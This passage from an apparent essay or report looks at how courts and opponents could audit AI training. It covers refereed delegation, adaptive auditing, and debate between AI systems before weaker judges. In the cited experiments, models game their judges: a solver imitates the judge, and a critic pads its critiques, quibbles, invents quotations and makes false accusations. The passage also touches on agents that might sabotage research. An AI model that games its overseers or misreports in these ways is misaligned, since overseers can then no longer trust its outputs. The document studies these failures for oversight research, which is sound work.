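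A single training step can still be too much for a referee with limited computing resources, since the checkpoint alone may take up many gigabytes. *Verde* therefore breaks the disputed step into individual operations, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, and finds the first one on which the records differ. If the two sides disagree about which operation comes next, the referee checks the specified design. If they disagree about the operation's inputs, the referee traces them back to something both sides have already accepted. The referee has to calculate something only if they disagree about the output, and this calculation takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

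A company would not need an opponent if it produced a cryptographic proof that it ran the computation correctly. According to Arun and colleagues, such a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as the original run. They cite about 15 minutes per training step for a small network, and at that rate the run in the example would take 30 years to prove. Checking takes far less computation when an opponent repeats the training, but the total is still at least twice that of training once.

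She also needs the data and the hardware. These are manageable for a classifier trained on a few thousand labelled emails, but most litigants could not repeat the training of a large language model. If she is dishonest too, perhaps because the company has paid her to go along with it, the referee will accept a wrong result.

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) try to spare the checker a full rerun by combining quick fingerprints of the model's behaviour with occasional demands to replay part of the training. They tested this method on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. Replays take little compute but can miss tampering. If a company tampered with 1% of the steps, replaying 300 steps at random would hit at least one of them 95% of the time. If it tampered with only one step in a million, random replays would almost certainly miss it, but halving would find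 it.

### Arithmetic that does not repeat

The halving procedure works only if two honest parties get exactly the same numbers, and ordinary training doesn't guarantee that. Computers round the result of every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant figures, adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and adding that to 1.00 gives 1.008, which rounds to 1.01.

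Graphics processors split long sums into pieces and add them in parallel. Different chips split the sums differently, which changes the rounding. So two honest runs on different chips soon differ in their last digits, which makes their hashes completely different. The first disagreement the referee found would be only a rounding difference. Ignoring differences below a set limit would help, but a cheat could then nudge the model by less than that limit at every step.

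Arun and colleagues wrote a software library, RepOps, that performs the operations in a fixed order on any suitable chip. With RepOps, training a model with a billion parameters took 67% longer on one processor and 374% longer on another with less memory. The 2025 version also worked only when each side used a single processor, while companies train large models on many at once. *OPEN-1B* (2026) removes this limit by putting the training data in an order that does not depend on how many machines share the work, so an auditor with one device can replay any step that the whole cluster performed.

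The two sides must also use the same random numbers. *SciCheck* (2026) points out that two runs of the same procedure from different random starting weights produce different models, both valid. If the recipe doesn't specify the random numbers, a mismatch between the two sides' models doesn't prove that either side departed from the recipe.

### A faithful run of a bad recipe

Even a perfect rerun only shows that the company did what it said it did. If the company's lawyers labelled complaints about promotion as irrelevant, an opponent who repeats the training with those labels will get the same slanted classifier and find no discrepancy to report to the referee. She would have to challenge the labels themselves, which the critical points protocol allows.

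The company may also have trained many models and disclosed only the one it liked. In *Adversarial Multiplicity*, Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026) observe that such a model can still be reproduced exactly from the disclosed code and data, and recommend that developers register in advance how they will choose a model. *SciCheck* similarly has developers post the data, design and settings before training starts.

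### Checking the finished model instead

An opponent who can show that a model performs badly may not care how it was made. Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff (2021) asked whether somebody can check a trained model with much less data than it would take to train one. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) credits them with formalizing the question. Their method is an interactive proof, in which a powerful but untrusted party convinces a weaker one by answering its questions. The powerful party must prove that the model is "probably approximately correct", meaning that its error rate is very likely to be close to the best that any model of its type could achieve.

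Checking a trained model is easy if a perfect model exists. The best possible error rate is then zero, so the checker tests the trained model on random examples and rejects it if it makes too many mistakes. According to *Interactive proofs for verifying (quantum) learning and testing* (2024), the number of examples she needs depends on the accuracy she wants, not on the size of the problem.

If no perfect model exists, an error rate of 10% might be the best anyone could do, or it might come from careless training. Goldwasser and her co-authors showed that checking takes much less work than learning for some problems and just as much for others. The checker can have the company label most of the examples, then compare its answers with a few that she has labelled in secret. According to the formula in Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2025), *Refereed Learning*, measuring the error rate to within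 one percentage point would require the company to label roughly 10,000 examples and the checker to label roughly 100.

A requesting party usually can't do this, because the company has all the documents. *Refereed Learning* considers a checker who can question two rivals. Suppose the employee's expert has trained a second classifier and says it is better than the company's. The judge picks documents at random and asks each side for the correct labels and for what each classifier said. If the answers all match, the judge counts each classifier's errors. If any differ, the judge personally checks one disputed answer and accepts all the answers from the side that got it right.

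One check is enough because the theory assumes that one side follows the protocol and answers every question correctly. Canetti and colleagues think the protocols would often work with two self-interested rivals too, and note that a business already uses a related protocol to give competing parties a reason to be truthful. Document review is harder because lawyers disagree in good faith about borderline emails, and a party could lose every other disputed label over one honest mistake.

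A random sample may show no difference between two classifiers that are almost equally good. For these cases, Canetti and colleagues use halving again, on the set of all possible inputs. One side states the total number of errors and the number in each half, and the other side points to a half where the count is wrong. They repeat this on that half until the judge has only one input to check. The judge does very little work, but the two sides may have to examine nearly every possible input, which is infeasible for inputs as varied as email.

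### An auditor who searches until something fails

In practice, an opponent will probably test a system where she expects it to fail, check each result as it comes in, and stop once she has what she wants. But a standard statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate has that rate only if she fixes the number of observations beforehand. If she checks after every result and can continue indefinitely, she is certain to get a false alarm eventually.

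*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that lets an auditor search freely while still limiting false alarms. The method tests two opposing hypotheses. The first is that the system meets a minimum standard in every category above a certain size. The second is that, within a set number of observations, the auditor's search will settle on a category that falls short. Evidence against the first hypothesis means the auditor has found a failure, and evidence against the second means the system has passed her audit.

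The classifier in the running example had an elusion rate of about 1.1%, well under the 3% ceiling in the Cerebras protocol. But suppose 7,050 of the 10,000 responsive emails it missed were among the 47,000 discarded emails to or from the promotions committee. Those emails make up 5% of the discard pile, and their elusion rate is 15%. The employee knows about the committee and tells her auditor to look there.

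The auditor then tests the claim by betting against it. The company says that in every category making up at least 5% of the pile, it was right to discard at least 97% of the emails. She starts with an imaginary dollar, picks a category, and draws an email from it at random. If the email is responsive, her money is multiplied by 5. If not, it is multiplied by about 0.876. These odds are fair if the true rate is 97%, because 3% of 5 plus 97% of 0.876 comes to 1. If the true rate is higher, she loses money on average.

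She can declare a failure once she has $20. Three responsive emails among the first 16 would be enough. If the true elusion rate were 15%, she would need fewer than 30 emails on average. The random sample in the Cerebras protocol needs about 2,400 and measures only the overall rate.

The limit on false alarms follows from the fairness of the bets. If the company's claim is true, no strategy can raise her average total above the dollar she started with. If she had more than a 1 in 20 chance of reaching $20, she could stop whenever she got there and average more than a dollar, which is impossible. So the false-alarm rate is at most 5%, whichever categories she picks and whenever she stops. To limit the rate to 1%, she would have to reach $100.

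The guarantee depends on rules that an opponent would be tempted to break:

- She may choose the category, but chance must choose the email.
- She must fix each bet before she sees the result.
- She must count her losing bets. If she ran 14 separate audits, each starting with a new dollar, and reported only the best, the risk of a false alarm could be about 50%.
- She cannot have the final say on what is responsive, since three generous labels could be enough to win.

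A run of early losses can leave her almost nothing to bet. After ten correctly discarded emails in a row, she would have about 27 cents. Zhou and colleagues deal with this by dividing the stake in advance among bets that start at different times, so that she has some money left when she finds the right category. The version that did best in their tests also adjusts the odds as she learns how bad the failure is.

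### What it takes to pass

Clearing a system takes longer than showing that it fails. Zhou and colleagues prove that no test can usefully reject the auditor's hypothesis before her budget runs out, because her next observation might still reveal a failure. Once the budget runs out, a second set of bets starts, in the system's favour. If these bets assume a rate of 99% instead of 97%, it would take 147 correctly discarded emails in a row to reach $20. The two hypotheses cannot both be true, so the overall risk of wrongly rejecting one stays at 5%.

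A pass means the system has no failures if the auditor's strategy would eventually find any that exist and her budget is large enough. If she searches lazily, it means only that she found none. Zhou and colleagues simulated a system that answered science questions and gave it a weakness in chemistry. Auditors who followed a fixed plan often passed the system, while an auditor who knew about the weakness needed only 15 to 25 observations to expose it.

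They also audited a real system that uses a language model to extract facts about patients' lives, such as their housing or drug use, from clinical notes. Its answers matched those of human readers 88% of the time overall, but only 58% in its worst category. The software auditor was not given the categories, but it learned to concentrate on those where the system did poorly.

A pass means more from an auditor who badly wanted to find a failure, so opposing auditors have an advantage over lenient ones. But an opponent can avoid ever giving a pass by stopping before her budget runs out, so a judge who wants to be able to clear a system would have to order her to finish. The experiments used software auditors with no stake in the result, so they don't show how a litigant would behave.

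### What each procedure needs from the judge

None of these procedures requires a judge who understands machine learning, but each needs a different kind of help from the court.

| Procedure | What the judge decides | What the court must arrange first | What limits false accusations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical points protocol | Whether a disputed document is responsive | A third party to hold every document | The court's ruling on each document |
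| Refereed delegation | The result of one calculation | A fixed recipe, hashes from both sides and repeatable arithmetic | The calculation, which also exposes a false accuser |
| Adaptive auditing | Whether the failures in the sample are real | The standard, the smallest category that counts and a full record of the bets | A false-alarm rate of at most 5%, if the labels are right |

Courts routinely decide whether a document is responsive, but the critical points protocol could give them many more of these decisions to make, because its rules don't penalize the employee's lawyers for disputing every label. A court could discourage this by making whoever loses a dispute pay for it. In refereed delegation, the judge could be a computer program, since the last step doesn't depend on opinion.

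Adaptive auditing requires the most from a court in advance. Somebody has to decide whether the standard should be 97% or 90%, and whether a category with 5% of the documents is big enough to matter. These choices can't be made by mathematics alone, and the parties would probably fight over them much as they now fight over recall.

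## Debate between AI systems before a weaker judge

A referee can recompute one training step, but no calculation will show whether a company's lawyers read a document request too narrowly. The two sides have to argue that question in words, and the judge may know far less about the subject than either of them. AI researchers have studied a similar problem since 2018 under the name of debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. The researchers wanted to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors, not to run lawsuits, but their experiments have an advantage over most real audits because the experimenters know which side was right.

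### Narrowing a claim until the judge can check it

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a debate game in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems see a question, state their answers, and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which system gave more true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and the developer trains both systems to win. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, honesty is the winning strategy, and a model trained this way should answer honestly even outside a debate.

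Suppose one debater, Alice, says there are 78,500 prime numbers below a million, when there are 78,498. The judge can't count them all, but she can tell whether any one number is prime. The debaters therefore repeatedly halve the range in dispute, as in refereed delegation. Each time, Alice gives a count for each half, and her opponent, Bob, points to one that is wrong. After about 20 splits they are arguing about a single number, which the judge checks.

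Debaters can also narrow a dispute in ordinary language. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which one system writes a large piece of software and another reviews it. The reviewer says that a function gives a wrong result. The first system traces the calculation, the reviewer objects to one step that relies on a software library, and the first system cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the company runs a different version of the library. The judge can look up the version number without understanding the rest of the code.

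A debate like this follows a single line of argument, so it can be short even if the whole case would fill a book. Its rules are stricter than a courtroom's, since a debater loses by switching to a different argument or by having a single point refuted. But both debaters may give the same answer, so neither has to defend something false. By contrast, a lawyer auditing the other side's classifier has a client and can't change sides if the classifier turns out to be good.

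Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, the study of how much computing different problems require, to show which problems a judge could settle by watching a debate. A judge who can only check an answer and its supporting evidence with reasonable effort can settle problems in a class called NP, but if she can watch a debate whose length grows moderately with the size of the problem, she can settle any problem in a class called PSPACE. PSPACE covers every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes, including perfect play in versions of Go that limit the number of turns. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that the judge need not read the whole debate. The number of places she has to look grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size, so doubling the size adds a roughly fixed number of checks.

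The PSPACE result assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge follows a fixed procedure without error. Irving and colleagues call these arguments analogies and do not expect real systems to reach all of PSPACE. The result doesn't show that people are good enough judges, or that a debater with limited abilities can find its opponent's mistake. Debate also needs real evidence, so it is useless if Alice and Bob disagree about how a coin landed and nobody can show the judge the coin.

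In the paper's only formal experiment, two programs argued about which digit a handwritten image showed. The judge, an image classifier, saw only the few pixels they chose to reveal, and they could not fake a pixel. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels, and 88.9% of the time when an honest debater and a liar chose the six pixels and the liar had to name its false digit in advance. When the liar could adapt its claim during the debate, the honest debater won only 74.4% of the time. It would be easy to take the same precaution in an audit by making the company say how it trained its classifier before it learns what its opponent will examine.

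### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Real debaters often can't find the flaw in a false argument, though a perfect debater always could. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) tested debate with human debaters and judges and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated-argument problem.

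Suppose Alice supports a false conclusion with a 1,000-step argument. One step is wrong, but even she doesn't know which. Bob can tell that the conclusion is false, but the rules require him to point to the bad step, and if he guesses, he has a one in 1,000 chance of being right. The judge can't reject every long argument in which nobody can find a flaw, because a sound argument would look the same. A developer could unintentionally cause this problem in an audit by defending its system with a report so long and intricate that no reader could say where it goes wrong.

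One remedy is to make Alice write out the whole argument in steps a person can check. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the full argument may be too long for even a powerful AI system to produce.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead relieve Bob of the duty to find the flaw. In their prover-estimator debate:

1. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true.
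3. Alice picks one of these probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They continue in the same way on that smaller claim, until it is simple enough for the judge to decide.

If Alice has hidden a flaw that neither of them can find, Bob can give all her claims low probabilities, and she can't show that any of those probabilities is unreasonable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can beat a dishonest Alice on average, using not much more computation than she does. In effect, the burden of proof falls on the side that makes the claim, as it falls on the better-informed party in Shin's model of arbitration.

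However, Alice can lose with a sound argument if it is too delicate. For example, if her conclusion needs 100 independent steps to be right and Bob is 99% sure of each, the conclusion has only a 37% chance of being true. Alice therefore needs a stable argument, one in which small changes to these probabilities have little effect on the conclusion. In the software example, she would need enough overlapping tests that doubts about any one of them wouldn't matter much. If no stable argument exists, the protocol rejects the claim even if it is true. An early version of the main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability, which a later revision corrected.

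*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) handles the same class of problems with simpler rules. Alice splits her claim into smaller ones, as before. Bob then either shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or disputes one of the smaller claims.

In one example, Alice says a statistical assumption is justified because most of the published papers support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and she says 66 of them do. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 support it, so at least 17 of her 66 do not. Bob has about a one in four chance of finding one of these by picking from her 66 at random, and ten picks would catch her about 94% of the time. But if Alice says that exactly 50 of the 99 support it, being wrong about a single paper would overturn the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50. Under the new rules, he can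 instead object that her majority is too thin.

This protocol gives stronger guarantees than prover-estimator debate. Honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does, and this holds for every question, not just on average. The work required still grows quickly when claims rest on further claims. If Bob has a one in four chance at each of five levels, he might catch a lie only once in 1,024 attempts, although checking every claim at the bottom would take about 9.5 billion checks. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol that uses human judgment only to obtain verdicts can do fundamentally better. To improve on it, researchers would have to assume something about how those verdicts relate to each other.

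All of these theories assume that the judge's final verdict on a simple claim is correct. Experiments are needed to test whether this holds for real judges.

### What the early experiments compared

Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues to the judge for one answer. Experimenters usually assign it the wrong answer half the time.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, report that early experiments with debate had mixed results. In 2022, short debates between people failed to help judges answer difficult reading questions. A 2023 study found that debates helped when the debaters were skilled people but not when they were copies of GPT-4. In that study, judges also worked with a single human adviser, and according to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many of their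 mistakes in that setting occurred because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. In 2024, researchers got good results with model debaters, again on reading questions where the judge could not see the text. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported a further gain from training debaters against copies of themselves.

Kenton and colleagues then tried nine kinds of task, including mathematics, coding and logic, with 128 questions for each. Debate beat consultancy on all nine. It also beat a judge answering alone on reading tasks where only the debaters had the article and a tool checked whether their quotations were genuine, but it did not beat a judge who could read the article herself. On the other tasks, debate had a small advantage or none over a judge answering alone. The researchers also let the AI system choose which answer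 to defend. A lone consultant then convinced the judge equally often whether it was right or wrong, while a debater who chose the wrong answer was much less successful.

### People who start with an opinion

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited judges with strong views, because real judges rarely begin with an open mind. Half of the 68 judges held mainstream beliefs about COVID-19, and half were sceptical of them. Each assessed several claims from a set of 121 that experts had checked against scientific papers. For each claim, the judge gave an answer, spent three rounds with either two debaters or one adviser, and then answered again. The debaters and advisers were all copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o with access to relevant sources, and judges could question them. There were 448 sessions of each kind.

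| Judges | One adviser: before | One adviser: after | Debate: before | Debate: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 61.4% | 60.0% | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Mainstream beliefs | 63.4% | 55.9% | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Sceptical beliefs | 59.3% | 64.3% | 62.0% | 69.0% |

Debate's advantage was about 10 percentage points overall and 15 among people with mainstream beliefs. Among sceptics it was just under 5 points, which could have been due to chance. Debate also gave judges a better sense of how likely they were to be wrong.

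The overall result for the single adviser combines two very different cases. The study's session counts imply that judges ended up right about 84% of the time when the adviser was right and 37% of the time when it was wrong. When a wrong adviser contradicted judges who had started with the correct answer, it talked about half of them out of it. Judges therefore did better with a single adviser than with a debate when the adviser was right, but much worse when it was wrong. If judges kept responding the same way, debate would give better results only if the adviser were right less than about 70% of the time.

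*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study with 507 people. It covered ten little-known scientific and technological developments, with ten pairs of true and false statements about each. About half the participants started with a false general belief about the topic. The debaters were copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and each had three turns of up to 100 words. Each participant judged only one case, so nobody could learn from an earlier debate.

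Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, a statistically significant gain, but fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy. The debate group happened to start lower, which left it more room to improve. Its final score was still only modestly better than the 50% expected from guessing, since each question had two possible answers. People were more accurate when they were confident. In the debate and group-discussion conditions combined, those who reported confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but only about 28% of judgments were that confident.

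Grouping the judges and combining their votes, weighted by confidence, worked better. Accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% afterwards. Letting judges discuss the case after the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. In a dispute about training, a court might therefore learn more from several assessors who report separately than from a panel that has to agree.

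### When a model does the judging

Human judges are slow and expensive, so developers would like models to judge most debates. Carro and colleagues ran more than 40 experiments with model judges and found that debate helped some models and harmed others. When the models were not told what to believe at the start, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that could have been chance, and Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

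The researchers also told models to hold true or false general beliefs, to imitate people with opinions. After a debate, Claude Sonnet 4 moved further towards whichever belief it had been given, and its accuracy when given a false belief fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy when given a false belief rose from 3.5% to 20.2%, which is still very poor.

Another weakness of panels of identical models was that outnumbered judges gave up correct views more often than they corrected wrong ones. In panels of three, the rates were 25.8% and 17.7%. When the panel mixed different models, the rates were 18.7% and 25.8%, although with only three judges that reversal could have been chance. In mixed panels of seven, deliberation raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%.

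In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked more closely at what makes a model a useful judge. A stronger model solved a problem and defended its answer. In the debate version, a critic then said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The study used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 test, all with answers a program could check. The judge could see the whole problem, and no model had to defend an answer it disagreed with.

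The researchers measured the judge's accuracy with macro-F1, which combines precision and recall and gives equal weight to correct and incorrect answers. They also read samples of the verdicts to see how often a judge that reached the right verdict had checked the answer for itself.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy, in points | Judge checked for itself: consultancy | Judge checked for itself: debate |
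|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate clearly helped with the first three pairs but not with the other two. In the first three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarized what the critic had said. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and a simpler prompt cut the first pair's gain to 7.3 points. Still, a court could ask whether an opposing expert is better than the court at spotting a bad classifier,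 and whether anyone will check what she says.

Most of the benefit came from judges rejecting wrong answers they would otherwise have accepted. The critic's first statement produced almost all of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal changed very few verdicts.

### Debaters who play to the judge

Unlike the critic in that study, an opposing auditor is rewarded for winning. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) also rewarded its critic for winning. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains a model on another model's verdicts. The danger is reward hacking, in which the model learns to get favorable verdicts without getting better at the task.

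The researchers trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve mathematics problems, with the weaker Flash Lite as the judge. The judge never saw the correct answers. Without a critic, the solver began to insert comments that imitated the judge, and by 60% of the way through training almost all of its solutions contained them. The judge accepted more and more wrong answers, and the solver's accuracy fell.

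In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which earned whatever reward the solver lost. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the researchers trained directly on correct answers, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between those two. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak instead of collapsing, which matters because nobody can tell when to stop training without an answer key.

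The critic also learned to manipulate the judge. In early trials it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words stopped this, but it also prevented the critic from explaining subtle errors properly. Under one set of instructions, the critic was supposed to confirm correct solutions, but it learned to quibble because only quibbling earned a reward. This suggests that a professional duty to be fair may not do much to restrain an opposing auditor whose pay depends on winning.

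When the researchers weakened the judge further, the critic invented quotations and falsely said that the solver had misread the question. Letting the solver reply made the judge more accurate, even though the replies were full of bold type and accusations. The critic's false claims may explain why rebuttals mattered here but not in the study by Elasky and colleagues, where critics erred mostly by being too lenient. There is therefore more reason to let the audited side answer when the auditor has more to gain from finding fault.

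AI debaters, like lawyers and paid experts, sometimes have to argue for things they don't believe. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested whether this makes AI debaters less convincing. They started with 300 questions of opinion or moral judgment and kept the 145 on which four models gave consistent answers when the wording changed. The models then debated each other, sometimes defending their own views and sometimes the opposite, with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge.

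All four debating models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. However, another model, which compared individual arguments without knowing which side each debater believed, rated the insincere arguments as clearer and more relevant. The debaters also tended to choose whichever side they thought the judge would like. When they spoke in turn, the second speaker won significantly more than half the time in five of the six match-ups.

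The questions had no correct answers, so the study can't show whether the truth tends to win. The judge chose the same side of a question in 78 to 86% of repeated trials, whoever was arguing, which suggests that its own opinion mattered more than the debate. For auditing, the advantage of speaking second is probably the most useful finding. A requesting party usually criticizes a search after the producing party has explained it, so a judge should either have both sides submit their arguments at the same time or let the producing party reply.

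### Why the results disagree

The studies disagree partly because they compare debate with different alternatives. Kenton and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that an adviser that argues for the wrong answer half the time is easy to beat. Elasky and colleagues made a fairer comparison, with an adviser that defends its own honest attempt, and debate still helped three of their five judges.

The human judges in Carro and colleagues' 2026 study also had more room to improve. They started below 50% accuracy, while most of the uninstructed commercial models started at around 85% or higher and had more correct answers to lose. But in Rahman and colleagues' study, models that imitated the human participants reached 78.5% after debates, compared with 70.1% for the people. The debaters in that study could cite sources and knew what kind of person the judge was imitating. The two studies therefore don't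 settle whether people or models make better judges, and the answer probably changes with each generation of models.

Debate worked well on the reading tasks where a tool confirmed that each quotation was real, because a debater could hide evidence but not invent it. In Kenton and colleagues' training experiment, the weakened judge accepted made-up quotations even though it could see the solution. Access to the evidence is therefore not enough if the judge doesn't check quotations against it.

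The usefulness of debate also depends on the gap in ability between the judge and the critic. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) found that a judge's success in debate rose with its general ability, so a very weak judge can't rely on the debaters alone. A judge far less able than the critic may be unable to tell a good objection from one that is only stated confidently. But the critic also has to know something the judge doesn't, because a judge who is as good as the critic gains nothing from hearing her.

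### From disputed answers to disputed training

A judge who reads only a developer's report on its system is much like a participant in a consultancy experiment. The experiments give some reason to add an opponent when the developer may well be wrong or dishonest, and less reason when it has a good record. But experimenters assign the adviser's answer at random, while a developer chooses what to report and may mislead by leaving things out, so the 70% break-even point in the COVID-19 study shouldn't be applied to companies.

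The bigger difference is that in most of these experiments the debaters dispute an answer, not a training record. They see the same question and are often copies of the same model. In an audit, the company has the labels, the instructions and the failed attempts, while its opponent may have only a summary. Bob can't dispute the false step if he has never seen it. In the reading experiments, both debaters see the article and only the judge doesn't. This is like a case in which the opponent can examine the whole training record and shows the court excerpts. These experiments support giving the opponent wide access and giving the judge a way to confirm that the excerpts are genuine, such as hashes that the company filed during training.

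Debate may also become something to audit. The UK AISI (the British government's AI Security Institute) has published a sketch of how a developer might argue that an AI research agent won't sabotage its work. The developer trains the agent through debate and argues that:

- the agent has become good at debate;
- being good at debate means it is mostly honest;
- it will not become much less honest in use;
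- the setting in which it works can tolerate some errors.

Someone would have to check the training before relying on the first two points. Kenton and colleagues' results suggest checking the critic's word limit, the critic's reward and the judge's strength, because each affected whether debate produced better answers or more effective manipulation.

Irving and colleagues also suggested giving each debater, at every turn, its opponent's earlier activations, which are the numbers a neural network computes while producing its output. They expected this to make deliberate lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute, because the debater would still have to convince a judge who can't read activations. They did not test the idea. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) also considers combining debate with transparency tools, which are methods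 for inspecting what happens inside a model.

Activations show what a model is computing now. To find out which documents its developer left out of the training data or how many earlier versions the developer discarded, an opponent would need the training history. Sharing internals is also easier between two copies of a model than between two litigants, because the nearest equivalent in a lawsuit to an opponent's private reasoning is often protected as attorney work product.

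## Experiments on who pays the auditor and what the auditor may see

Human auditors usually have a fee to earn and a client to keep, unlike two copies of a language model debating each other. Experiments with people show how much these incentives matter. Economists have changed who pays an auditor, psychologists have misled experts about which side had hired them, and political scientists have fined experts for lying. More recently, AI researchers have varied how much of a model an auditor can see. Most of these experiments did not involve AI, but they come much closer than a lawsuit can to isolating the effect of a single change.

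### Auditors whom the audited side pays

In the Indian state of Gujarat, the most polluting kinds of factory must have an environmental audit every year. For many of them, a private auditor visits three times, measures the pollution in the waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the state regulator. The factory chooses the auditor and pays the fee. The rules are meant to keep auditors neutral. A factory must change audit firms after three years, and the regulator can strike off a firm that files false reports.

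Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that plants paid an average of about $480 for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about $800, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings. To get accurate readings, the researchers sent staff from independent engineering colleges to repeat the measurements.

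The auditors had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust) and that 73% were in a narrow band just below it. The engineers found only 19% of plants in that band and 59% over the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

The experiment covered 473 plants and lasted two years. About half the plants carried on as before. For the others, the researchers and the regulator made four changes:

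- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditor a flat $900 from a central fund.
- Engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning the plant.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well the auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half of the auditors received $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

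False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator because it seldom used its harshest penalties for small violations. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed.

The reform changed how individual firms reported, not just whether good or bad auditors did the work. Some firms audited plants under both systems at the same time, 15 of them in the second year. Within the same firm, reports were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones.

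The researchers tested the four changes only as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but in the second year no group of plants had the other changes without the bonus. There is also good reason to think the changes depend on each other. A plant can still pay the auditor on the side if nobody checks her work, and even when her work is checked, a reputation for leniency still brings her business if the plant can replace her.

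The regulator in Gujarat achieved all this by changing the incentives of the same auditors, without handing the audits to an opponent such as a factory's aggrieved neighbours. Auditors' leniency towards companies that pay them is therefore not enough to justify bringing in an opponent. A court could instead appoint a lawyer to validate a document search, pay her from a fund the company can't control, and have another lawyer relabel a fifth of the documents she sampled.

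That repair depends on a measurement that two careful people would make the same way. The engineers used the same equipment and procedures as the auditors, so a large gap between their readings was hard to excuse. But lawyers disagree about borderline emails, so a bonus for matching a second lawyer's labels might reward guessing her opinions.

The reform also did not fully correct the auditors' reports. Under the new rules, auditors still reported 39% of particulate readings as just below the limit, while the engineers found 14% in that range. Duflo and colleagues warn that over a longer period the engineers might start colluding with the auditors. They estimate, very tentatively, that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300.

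### Experts who lean without noticing

An auditor who invents a reading knows that it is false, but experts can also favour the side that hired them while believing that they are being fair. This bias is hard to measure in real trials because, as the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* explains, lawyers look for experts who are likely to support their case. If the prosecution's expert rates an offender as dangerous, loyalty may have influenced her rating, or the prosecution may have picked her because she rates most offenders as dangerous.

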